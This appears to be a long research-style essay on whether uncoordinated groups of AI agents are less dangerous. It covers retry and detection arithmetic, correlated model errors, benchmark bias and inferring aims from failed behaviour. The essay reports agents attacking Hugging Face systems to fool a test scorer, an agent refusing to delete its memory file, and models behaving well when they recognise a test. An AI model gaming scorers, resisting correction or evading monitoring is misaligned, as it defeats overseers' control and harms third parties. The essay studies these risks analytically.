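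The longest activity was a conversation that lasted at least nine days. A researcher had told Ash and an agent called Flux to reply to each other's messages and ask follow-up questions, and while doing so they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested. The instruction to keep replying explains why the conversation lasted, and the agents met no obstacles, although the protocol looks like a project of their own.

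Ash's refusal to delete its memory file is a more interesting candidate for a consistent goal. A researcher who was upset about a real breach of privacy pushed Ash into one concession after another, and it even agreed to leave the server. But it would not delete the file, even when several other people pressed it to. Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash treated the continuity of its identity as non-negotiable. That is too strong, because in another of their cases Ash deleted all of its memory files when it mistook an impersonator for its owner.

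The agents also steadily resisted some harmful requests. One agent refused more than 14 variations of the same kind of attack. In another case, a researcher made the same request to two agents, Doug and Mira, and only Mira complied. Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a stricter policy without anyone telling them to discuss it. This is the clearest example in the trial of a group settling on a common way of behaving, and it made the group more cautious.

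The agents most consistently tried to satisfy whoever was speaking to them, particularly if that person was insistent. That is a stable disposition, but it doesn't lead to any particular outcome, so it isn't an effective aim in the sense used here. It also gives little reason to think that systems without firm aims are safer. An agent that will work for anybody can end up carrying out a stranger's harmful plan, and its actions will then be consistent because they follow that plan.

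### Why the two cases can't settle how common this is

In the Hugging Face incident, a group of agents duplicated work, acted on a false belief, and lost some of its members to failed experiments, but still pursued a harmful subgoal for days. This one case is enough to show that poor coordination doesn't rule out a steady aim. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about security, where one concrete example is enough to prove a weakness.

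Neither case shows how often this happens. People investigated the incident because it was serious, and the twenty researchers were trying to make their agents fail. *Agents of Chaos* is also weak evidence that poorly performing agents lack goals, since nobody gave its agents a demanding goal and then obstructed them. Most of its cases involve one agent and a human, so they reveal less about groups than one would expect from the setting.

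The differences between the two cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. The OpenAI agents each had a scored task, and many had budgets that lasted for days. They ran on different models, and there were about 200 times as many of them. Any of these differences could explain why a shared subgoal appeared in one case and not in the other. My guess is that the impossible tasks were the cause, because they gave hundreds of agents the same problem at the same time. Researchers could test this by running the same model on solvable and impossible tasks, with and without contact between the agents, and counting how many agents target the scorer.

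## Does combining many unreliable agents make a group less dangerous?

The best argument that combining unreliable agents makes a group less dangerous starts from Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, in which effective capability is total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently. An agent with a capability of 1 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 0.8. Ten such agents have a total capability of 10, but if they duplicate work and undo each other's changes until only 5% of that capability is applied coherently, the group's effective capability is 0.5, which is lower than that of one agent working alone.

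A group has to be very disorganised for this to happen, because ten agents fall below one only if their coherent fraction is less than a tenth of the single agent's. In the consultancy experiments, groups running on GPT-5-Mini did worse at business than single agents, but groups running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better.

The other part of the case is that long plans often fail even when each step usually works. If every step must work and the errors are independent, a plan of 20 steps that each work 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and a plan of 69 steps that each work 99% of the time fails slightly more often than it succeeds. So if serious harm requires long plans, unreliable agents should rarely complete one.

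### How failure builds up over a long plan

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a roughly constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a human. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks will complete 49% of two-hour tasks. Ord thought this pattern suggested that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. But it describes the product of the success rates of a task's steps as only a baseline, which agents can beat if they recover from errors.

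Ord later changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that the risk of failure probably falls during a task, which would make long plans more feasible than the constant-risk model suggests.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show this. In an invented example, half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 20% risk. The average risk falls from 10.5% at the first step to 1.3% at the twenty-first, even though the risk within each task stays the same, because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed by then. Zhao's own analysis, which compares repeated runs of the same task, gives some evidence that the risk does not fall for five of the models METR tested, but it rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

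The 36% figure also assumes that nobody notices a failed step and repeats it. A group that can tell at once whether each step worked, and can safely redo it if not, will nearly always finish. It will need about 21 tries on average, counting repeats, to complete the 20 steps.

Voting can have a similar effect when the agents can't check a step directly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. Their version had 20 disks and took 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system asked fresh agents for answers until one answer led every other by three votes, and it finished the puzzle without an error.

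If each vote is right with probability p, and the only rival is one wrong answer, then the chance of getting all s steps right with a lead of k votes is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If each agent has a 95% chance of getting a step right, requiring a three-vote lead at each step raises the group's chance of completing the 20-step plan from 36% to 99.7%, even though the agents are no more reliable than before.

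This result shows that a group of unreliable agents can be reliable, but the task suited the method very well. Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the winning strategy, each move had one right answer, and the system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. Few harmful plans have a known correct next move. The result also depends on the agents making different mistakes, which they did here. When GPT-4.1-mini went through a sample of 10,000 moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times.

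### What averaging removes

Hägele and colleagues tested a simpler way of combining unreliable answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, the set of hard science questions, and averaged the probabilities the model gave each option across groups of up to 32 answers. They then compared ten groups of the same size to measure how much the averages varied. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging 16 answers cut it to about a sixteenth, but bias stayed the same.

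The table applies this result to systems X and Y, which aim at a point 3 units off target and at the target itself.

| | Bias² | Variance, one run | Error, one run | Variance, average of 16 | Error, average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 9 | 16 | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| System Y | 0 | 25 | 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Averaging 16 runs makes Y accurate and cuts X's error by more than half, but nine tenths of X's remaining error comes from consistently aiming at the wrong point. If that point is a harmful outcome, averaging makes X more dangerous, even though an evaluator who looked only at total error would report a large improvement. Assuming a normal distribution, a single run of X lands within 2 units of that point 38% of the time, compared with about 95% for the average of 16 runs.

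Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for most real-world actions, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. The database composite can average 16 estimates of the number of duplicate records, but not 16 deletions. Its agents could vote on a deletion before carrying it out, which helps prevent bad decisions but not mistakes in carrying them out.

When agents act separately, their irreversible errors add up instead of cancelling. If each of 16 agents has an independent 5% chance of accidentally deleting the backups, there is a 56% chance that at least one of them will. Such a group is more dangerous than one agent even if it has no aim.

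### Agents that make the same mistakes

The sums for X and Y assume that the 16 runs scatter independently. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many agents join. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about votes and compares such a group to an echo chamber.

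*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. With the same correlation, X's 16 runs would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and averaging them would cut its variance from 16 to about 7 instead of 1.

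Other work finds the same weakness in different subjects. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models were each right about 82% of the time, and their majority vote was right 82.93% of the time. It would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

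Choosing better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are now old, but the trend gives no reason to expect newer ones to err more independently.

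When agents are copies of a single model, much of their error is bias they share, which averaging their answers doesn't remove. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked groups of up to 30 agents for rough numerical estimates. About 87% of the squared error was bias shared by a model's answers to the same question, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

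The Towers of Hanoi agents probably avoided this because their errors were slips on an easy step. Questions that invite a particular misunderstanding can lead many models to the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

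Shared mistakes limit what a group can achieve, which is somewhat reassuring if its goal is harmful, but they also weaken the group's internal checks. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A reviewer agent that tends to make the same mistakes as the workers will approve the errors it is meant to catch. A false belief can also send the whole group in one direction, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to get past a check that didn't exist.

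### Many tries, one success

Some harmful tasks need to succeed only once. A group with a 5% chance of success per try would score poorly on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but over 50 independent tries it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

Repeated tries are not fully independent in practice. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, the agent either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs at a task in METR's data. If the runs were independent, that would happen in about 60% of the sets. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar pattern on school mathematics problems, where a single agent was right 34.3% of the time on average across 13 small models. Thirty independent tries at that rate would almost always include a right answer, but at least one of 30 agents was right on only 54.4% of the problems.

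Suppose the 5% success rate on the harmful task is an average over targets, half of which can't be broken and half of which break in 10% of tries. Fifty tries at one target would then succeed just under 50% of the time, instead of 92%. Changing methods between tries, as the Hugging Face attackers did, should bring the figure back up. Variation between agents, which ruins an average, can therefore help here, because agents that all try the same thing learn little from the fiftieth failure.

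The group must also recognise success. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the group's vote was right only 84.3% of the time. If the models could have tested their answers, the group would have scored 98.4%. Attackers often don't need a vote because they can test each attempt, for example by trying a stolen password on the account.

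Detection works against retries. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and d the chance that someone catches a failed try and stops the whole group. After each try, the group has succeeded with probability p, someone has stopped it with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise it tries again. With no limit on the number of tries, its chance of succeeding before anyone stops it is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

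| Chance that someone catches a failed try | Chance of eventual success, at 5% per try |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |

Fairly weak monitoring therefore greatly reduces the group's chance of success. Catching about one failed try in twenty halves it, and catching one in five lowers it to about 21%.

Clumsiness is most reassuring when getting caught ends the group's attempts, because a clumsy group fails more often and its failures are probably easier to notice. If the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) drops from 5% to 2.5% while the chance that a failed attempt is caught (d) rises from 20% to 40%, the chance that the group eventually succeeds drops from 21% to 6%.

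However, the formula applies only if one detection stops every agent. Suppose 50 agents work separately, and catching one stops only that agent. Each still has a 21% chance of succeeding, and at least one almost certainly will if their chances are independent. In the Hugging Face attack, the remaining agents carried on after a large fraction of the group had stopped.

### Which harmful tasks suit an unreliable group?

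The answer depends mostly on whether the group can retry, whether it can check its progress, whether someone will catch its failures, and whether anyone can undo the result. The table gives rough ratings of three invented tasks on these points.

| Harmful task | Retries | Checkable progress | Detection of failed tries | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a security flaw in a downloaded copy of a program | As many as the budget allows | Good, since each attack on the copy works or fails | Very unlikely | Partial: the maker can fix the flaw once someone reports it |
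| Talking a bank's staff into approving a series of false transfers | Few | Poor, since the group can only guess from their replies | Likely | Often good, if the bank acts quickly |
| Deleting a company's only backups | One try may be enough | Good | Likely only if a person must approve deletions | None |

When a group of agents looks for a security flaw, unreliability mainly makes the search slower and more expensive. The group can fail thousands of times in private and keep the one attack that works, so a low success rate on single attempts is a poor measure of the danger.

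The bank fraud is much more like the 20-step plan that succeeds 36% of the time. The group can't quietly repeat a conversation that went wrong, and one suspicious employee can end the scheme. Replacing a capable agent with a disorganised group probably makes this harm less likely.

The danger to the backups comes from the agents' unreliability. An agent can delete them by mistake while trying to tidy up, and even a group that always notices its mistakes afterwards would notice this one too late.

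A single plan can combine these conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their early experiments inside OpenAI's test environment, where failures did little to set the group back. They didn't face defenders who could shut them out until they turned to another company's systems.

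## Does the choice of benchmark tasks bias what failure studies show about danger?

The three harmful tasks in the previous section have little in common with the tasks in failure studies. For example, nearly half of the runs behind MAST come from groups writing small programs such as chess or tic-tac-toe. The table adds up the runs that Cemri and colleagues list for each benchmark.

| Task | Benchmark | Runs | Share |
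|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a small program | ProgramDev, ProgramDev-v2 | 790 | 48% |
| School mathematics | GSM-Plus | 223 | 14% |
| Olympiad problems | OlympiadBench | 206 | 13% |
| General questions that need files or the web | GAIA | 195 | 12% |
| Multiple-choice general knowledge | MMLU | 168 | 10% |
| Fixing reported problems in GitHub projects | SWE-bench Lite | 30 | 2% |
| Using simulated apps for a person | AppWorld | 30 | 2% |

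Cemri and colleagues made the original 30 programming tasks fairly easy so they could isolate particular kinds of failure. GPT-4o powered 44% of runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20%, and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, together 24%. The rest used GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers were also selective about which systems they included. Manus, a commercial agent platform, solved 60% of the small programs, but they left it out of the dataset because they couldn't see its full traces.

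### What these tasks leave out

In each of these tasks, someone else sets the goal and the group's job is to produce an answer. A group writing a Sudoku game has little chance to show that it would rather do something else. It gets no free time, and nobody watches what it does with its tools after it finishes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, had days to develop their own projects.

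A harmful route would gain the group almost nothing either, since deceiving someone doesn't help to solve an olympiad problem. Two benchmarks are partial exceptions. A group fixing software might try to tamper with the tests, and the supervisor in AppWorld holds the user's passwords for the simulated apps. But these two benchmarks supply only 60 of the 1,642 runs. Even if a search of all 30 AppWorld runs found nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful runs could be almost 10%, because at that rate all 30 would still be harmless about 5% of the time.

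Harmless tasks also hide the danger of accidents. A group that carelessly overwrites a file in a tic-tac-toe project has made the same mistake as one that overwrites a hospital's records, but in the benchmark it is scored only as a broken game.

Scores measure how far a result falls short of the assigned goal, but neither they nor MAST's labels record what outcome the group moved toward instead. A group can also cause harm and still get a perfect score. The database composite would get full marks if it cleaned the database properly but also sent the customer records to an outside address.

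**The age and size of the models matter a lot.** Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT, another imitation software company, on the same 100 programming tasks with two open models. Their automated annotator found task derailment in 133 of the 200 runs on CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) but in only 9 of the 200 runs on Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion). Most of the derailment on CodeLlama probably happened because a weak model lost track of the conversation. All the models in the dataset date from early 2025 or before, and groups built on newer ones may fail differently.

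The number and type of failures also depend on the kind of task. In runs of the AG2 framework, the annotator assigned about 2.2 failure labels per run on school mathematics, 2.7 on general knowledge and 3.1 on olympiad problems. But coordination failures were slightly more common on the school problems (1.33 per run) than on the olympiad problems (1.21). Cemri and colleagues write that the school problems produced far fewer coordination failures, which doesn't match their figures.

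The failure rates that Cemri and colleagues report come from benchmarks, not from systems in use at companies. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* nevertheless cites them for its opening claim that multi-agent systems "fail in production" at rates between 41% and 87%. Treating the same rates as evidence about danger is even harder to justify, because the benchmark tasks at least resemble some production work, while hardly any of them resemble an opportunity for harm.

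### How much one failure should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a group has a steady harmful aim. After watching the group do something, the observer should update this to

0.1 × a / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × b)

where a is the chance of seeing that behaviour from a group with the aim, and b is the chance of seeing it from a group without it. The values of a and b in the table are invented.

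| What the group does | a | b | Probability of a harmful aim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a harmless task | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Deviates towards the harm on a task with a real conflict | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| Does not deviate on such a task | 50% | 90% | 6% |
| Deviates the same way on two such tasks | 25% | 1% | 74% |

Even a thousand failures on the harmless task would leave the probability unchanged, because both kinds of group fail it equally often. On a task with a real conflict, one deviation more than triples the probability, and one run without a deviation nearly halves it.

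Someone who finds failure reassuring could argue that the rates in the first row shouldn't be equal, because groups that can hold a steady aim may also be better at ordinary work. If such groups failed the harmless task only 50% of the time, one failure would lower the probability of a harmful aim from 10% to about 8.5%. That reassurance is small, and it depends on a link between steadiness and competence that MAST's runs can't establish.

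The last row assumes that the two deviations are independent, but they can easily share a cause. ChatDev's two Wordle programs with fixed word lists, for example, probably came from the same habit. If one flaw causes both deviations, the second adds little evidence. The two tasks would need to differ enough that a single habit couldn't explain both deviations.

### The same groups can look capable or hopeless

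Task choice also affects how competent a group looks, even when its agents and organisation stay the same. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six benchmarks. (This is a different Kim from the one who studied correlated errors.) The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and aimed to give groups and single agents the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

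In one kind of group, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the others, the agents debated, worked under an orchestrator, or did some of both. The table gives each group's average score as a change relative to the single agent's.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analyse companies | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
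| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across websites | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in real software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over everything, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents, a figure that describes hardly any of the tasks.

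The finance task divides up well. One agent could read news and regulations while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft task, which doesn't divide up, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A group under an orchestrator used its budget on messages about the same job, which needed only one agent. It assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting.

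Groups under an orchestrator beat the single agent by 81% on the finance task (Finance-Agent) and lost to it by 50% on the Minecraft task (PlanCraft). This difference is hard to attribute to inconsistent goals, because the same models filled the same roles and only the task changed. A study that used only one of these benchmarks would make groups of agents look either hopeless or formidable, depending on which one it used.

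Harmful tasks also differ in how easily they can be divided among agents. Many agents can search different programs for security flaws at the same time, so the finance result may be a better guide to that task than the Minecraft one. Persuading one bank employee in a single conversation is much harder to divide.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. If this holds, groups will look worse on any fixed benchmark as models improve, but may still help on harder tasks outside the benchmark, which plausibly include the most serious harmful tasks.

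These figures need some caution because two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, used only 20 tasks each, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points on each of their results. The paper's formula for predicting performance explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, hardly more than the 36% explained by the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents alone. The examples from the traces are stronger evidence for the contrast between finance and Minecraft than the formula is.

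### Later results

Most later comparisons show no general advantage for groups. *PACE* (2026) pools more than 700 comparisons from other studies. Groups beat a single agent limited to one attempt in 37% of the comparisons, and a single agent allowed several attempts in only 24%. Tasks that divide into parallel parts are among the exceptions. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave groups and single agents the same thinking budget on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents did at least as well as groups, unless the experiment made it hard enough for them to use the information they were given.

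The effect depends on the model as well as the task. In *WybeCoder* (2026), which has models write code along with proofs that it works, dividing a problem into subgoals clearly helped Gemini 3 but not GPT-5 or two Claude 4.5 models.

Step-by-step tasks are not always bad for groups. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a proof that a group's relative advantage grows with the length of a task, and gives the million-move Towers of Hanoi solution as an example. A single agent's performance can change as a task goes on, while a group loses something at each handoff. The paper measures both effects to try to predict the task length beyond which groups should outperform single agents. The diorite wall took a single agent three steps, so groups' losses on PlanCraft may not predict how they would perform on a harmful plan with hundreds of steps.

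A task can even shape how a group organises itself. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a result from Anthropic in which a team of agents had only messaging tools. On tasks that involved writing mathematics in Lean, a language for checking proofs, about a dozen helpers became sub-leaders between the main agent and the rest. When agents running the same model worked on a knowledge base, the group stayed flat. Someone who had seen only the second task might conclude that these agents don't form hierarchies.

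### Scenarios built to provoke harm

Studies that look for danger can have the opposite bias. Shen and colleagues built every scenario around a conflict between business and ethics, and chose software tasks in which no program could fully satisfy both goals. The rate of harm in these scenarios doesn't measure the rate in ordinary consulting, just as MAST's failure rates don't measure how often systems fail in production.

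Shen and colleagues acknowledge this. They claim only that in some realistic scenarios a model follows its developer's principles when it acts alone but not when it acts in a group. They also accept that groups might behave better than single agents in other applications.

To estimate how often harm would occur in ordinary work, a researcher would also need to know how often the conflict arises. If it arises in one job in 100, and groups take the harmful option in half of those cases, then 0.5% of all jobs end in harm. That is far below the 50% rate in the laboratory, but a company that ran 1,000 jobs a day would still produce about five harmful results.

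Forced trade-offs also make a deviation less informative. When no program can meet both goals, even a group with no harmful aim will often sacrifice some ethics. If such groups deviate 40% of the time instead of 10%, one deviation raises the observer's probability that the group has a harmful aim from 10% to only 12%, rather than to 36%.

Searching for a bad result weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a researcher tries ten independent scenarios and reports only that at least one produced a deviation. With the original rates of 50% and 10%, a group with a harmful aim would almost certainly deviate at least once, but a group without one would do so 65% of the time. The report should then raise the probability that the group has a harmful aim from 10% to just under 15%. Shen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reporting results for all twelve of their scenarios, though they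 designed each one to create a conflict.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test, which could bias the result either way. In an obviously staged dilemma, a model might play the villain because the story seems to need one, or behave unusually well because it expects to be watched. Suppose a group with a harmful aim recognises the test in four runs out of five and behaves well in those. Its deviation rate drops from 50% to 10%, the same as for a group without the aim, so the results don't distinguish the two groups.

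But recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and attacked to fool its scorer. Hiding the test from them might have prevented that attack, but researchers would then have missed a tendency worth knowing about.

### What failure studies are for

Cemri and colleagues could fairly reply that they wanted to make composites more reliable, not to measure danger. They released a program that developers can use to label the failures in their own traces. A supplied goal and a harmless task suit that purpose. An engineer can't easily debug a system without knowing what it was supposed to do, and a simple task makes it easier to see that the agents were at fault rather than the difficulty of the problem. This reply seems right, and the mistake lies with readers who use the failure rates to judge how dangerous composites are.

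A taxonomy of careless checks and lost information does describe one kind of danger well, the risk from insufficient capability, which Reid and colleagues consider the main risk for organisations today. A high failure rate is therefore a reason to expect accidents, but not a reason to think the group lacks consistent goals.

### A fairer sample of tasks

To measure danger, researchers could draw tasks at random from the work that companies give to groups of agents, before seeing how any group handles them. Few of these tasks would involve real conflicts. If groups did something harmful in 1% of runs, researchers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. They could therefore test a larger share of tasks with conflicts than ordinary work contains, and correct for this in the final estimate. If conflicts arise in 1% of real requests, for example, they could run 500 tasks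 with a conflict and 500 without, and give the first set a weight of 1%.

Each task with a conflict would also need versions without one. The table shows how this might work for the database composite, which in this example has access to an archive that the company must keep by law.

| Version | Instruction | What deleting the archive would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Remove duplicate records | Nothing |
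| Conflict | Remove duplicates and free 30% of the storage by this evening | It meets the storage target at once |
| Control | The same as in the conflict version | Nothing, because the archive's disk doesn't count towards the target |

A group that deletes the archive equally often in all three versions is probably careless. If it deletes the archive mainly in the conflict version, the reward is affecting its behavior. The control version separates the effect of the reward from the effect of a tight deadline.

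The sample should include both short and long tasks, and both tasks that divide into parallel parts and tasks that don't, because Kim and colleagues found large differences between them. Some runs should continue after the group has finished its assigned job, with its tools still switched on, so that it has a chance to show another goal. The evaluators should record what each deviation leads to, in successful runs as well as failed ones.

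A single agent should attempt every task too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* takes up the criticism that most existing comparisons also give the groups more information than the single agents, so nobody can tell whether coordination caused the difference in results. *PACE* adds that if a group has a program that checks its answers, the single agent should have it too. These controls matter as much for measuring harm as for measuring performance.

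Labelling the results would be fairly cheap. Cemri and colleagues paid an average of about $1.80 per trace for automated annotation, so 3,000 runs would cost around $5,400. Persuading companies to share real tasks and full traces, including those of commercial systems like Manus, would be much harder. So would building copies of their working environments that capable models wouldn't immediately identify as tests.

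## How can aims be inferred from behaviour that fails?

A better sample of tasks would give researchers a fuller record of what groups of agents do, but they would still have to work out each group's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't determine an agent's aims from its behaviour alone, even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

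They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them. In their framework, a reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. If π stands for the behaviour, then

p(R) = π

and the observer sees only π.

Suppose the database composite deletes the record of a customer who appears in the database only once. At least four explanations fit this run.

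| Explanation | Aim | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Good aim, badly pursued | Keep one record for every customer | Mistakes this record for a duplicate |
| Bad aim, well pursued | Make the database as small as possible | Picks the best action for the aim |
| No aim | None | Deletes this record whatever the aim |
| Good aim, pursued backwards | Keep one record for every customer | Picks the worst action for the aim |

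More runs would rule out some of these. If the composite keeps most other customers' records, for instance, it probably isn't trying to shrink the database. But more runs can't rule out every bad aim, because for any reward function R and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour when given R. One such planner produces the observed behaviour whatever R is.

The natural reply is that an observer should prefer simple explanations, and a planner that always picks the worst action seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Take any sensible pair of planner and reward function, and reverse both. The reversed planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so

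(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program. The explanation that an agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want, and acts against that aim, is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.

Other absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the sensible one. For example, an observer can say that the agent values whatever it does, which requires little more than a description of its behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, but they don't prove it. All their results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

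Someone who sees a hidden aim behind a group's failure has assumed something about how well the group plans, and so has someone who sees only confusion. Armstrong and Mindermann think aims can still be inferred, because people constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes and often agree. They conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observation.

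### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

One useful assumption is that the agent plans towards its goal but can look only a limited way ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on this assumption and tests it on plans that fail.

One test of the method is to infer an agent's goal in a maze with three gems, locked doors and keys that each work once. In one run, the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and opens the first door on the way to the blue gem. Because it didn't collect two other keys first, it can no longer reach the blue gem.

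1. The observer lists the possible goals and gives each a starting probability, here one third.
2. For each goal, the observer simulates agents that pursue it. Each simulated agent draws a random search budget, which limits how many situations it examines before it stops planning. Very large budgets are rare.
3. The simulated agent searches ahead from its current position. It favours situations with a low f, the cost of getting there plus the estimated distance left to the goal, and examines each with a probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). A larger γ makes the search more random.
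4. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan to a promising situation. It plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.
5. After each move by the real agent, the observer gives more weight to the simulated agents that predicted it. The total weight on a goal is that goal's new probability.

In the maze run, the method did not yet point to a single gem when the agent took the key. It ruled out the red gem when the agent passed that gem's door, and it pointed to the blue gem when the agent opened the first door.

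A mistake can reveal a goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of agents that want the blue gem plan too briefly and waste their key on that door, while 2% of agents that want the yellow gem open it. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the wasted key raises the probability that the agent wants the blue gem to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.02), or about 95%. A method that assumed perfect planning would give the move a probability of zero under both goals, so it could not use the move to tell them apart.

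Three quarters of the way through a run, the method ranked the true goal first in 74% of maze runs with three possible goals and 87% of simulated computer intrusions with twenty. These runs included both good and poor plans. In a pilot study, eight people guessed the goals in ten maze runs. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the method's and at 0.51 with those of an older approach that treats mistakes as random slips in action.

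The method's accuracy depends on how it assumes the agents plan. In a game where agents spell words with blocks, it was right 87% of the time when the agents estimated distances as it assumed, and 43% when they used a different estimate. On plans made by five human volunteers, it was right 73% of the time in the word game and 79% in the maze, so the assumption doesn't have to be exact.

The method also needs a list of goals that includes the true one. An investigator who listed only "merge the duplicates" and "shrink the database" would never find that a composite works towards confident summaries. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this requirement with a method that proposes possible goals based on what the agent has done so far. For example, when an agent in the word game puts an "i" on an "n", this method proposes "pink", and it can revise that guess if the next block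 doesn't fit.

To apply this to a group, an investigator would need a model of how groups fail that accounts for lost messages and careless reviews instead of a short search. MAST's list of failures is a start, but the investigator would also need to know how often groups with different aims make each kind of error.

### Separating ability from aim

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how strongly an agent pursues a goal. The measure is how much better an observer can predict the agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues the goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The observer may assume that the agent has any level of competence, and uses the level that best fits the behaviour.

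Their example is a mouse that can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If it moves towards the cheese with probability q, its score is

q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2

A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The measure can therefore detect a goal in an agent that often fails. But the score drops as the agent gets clumsier, so a clumsy mouse that strongly wants the cheese may score the same as a skilful one that wants it only slightly. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, although MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

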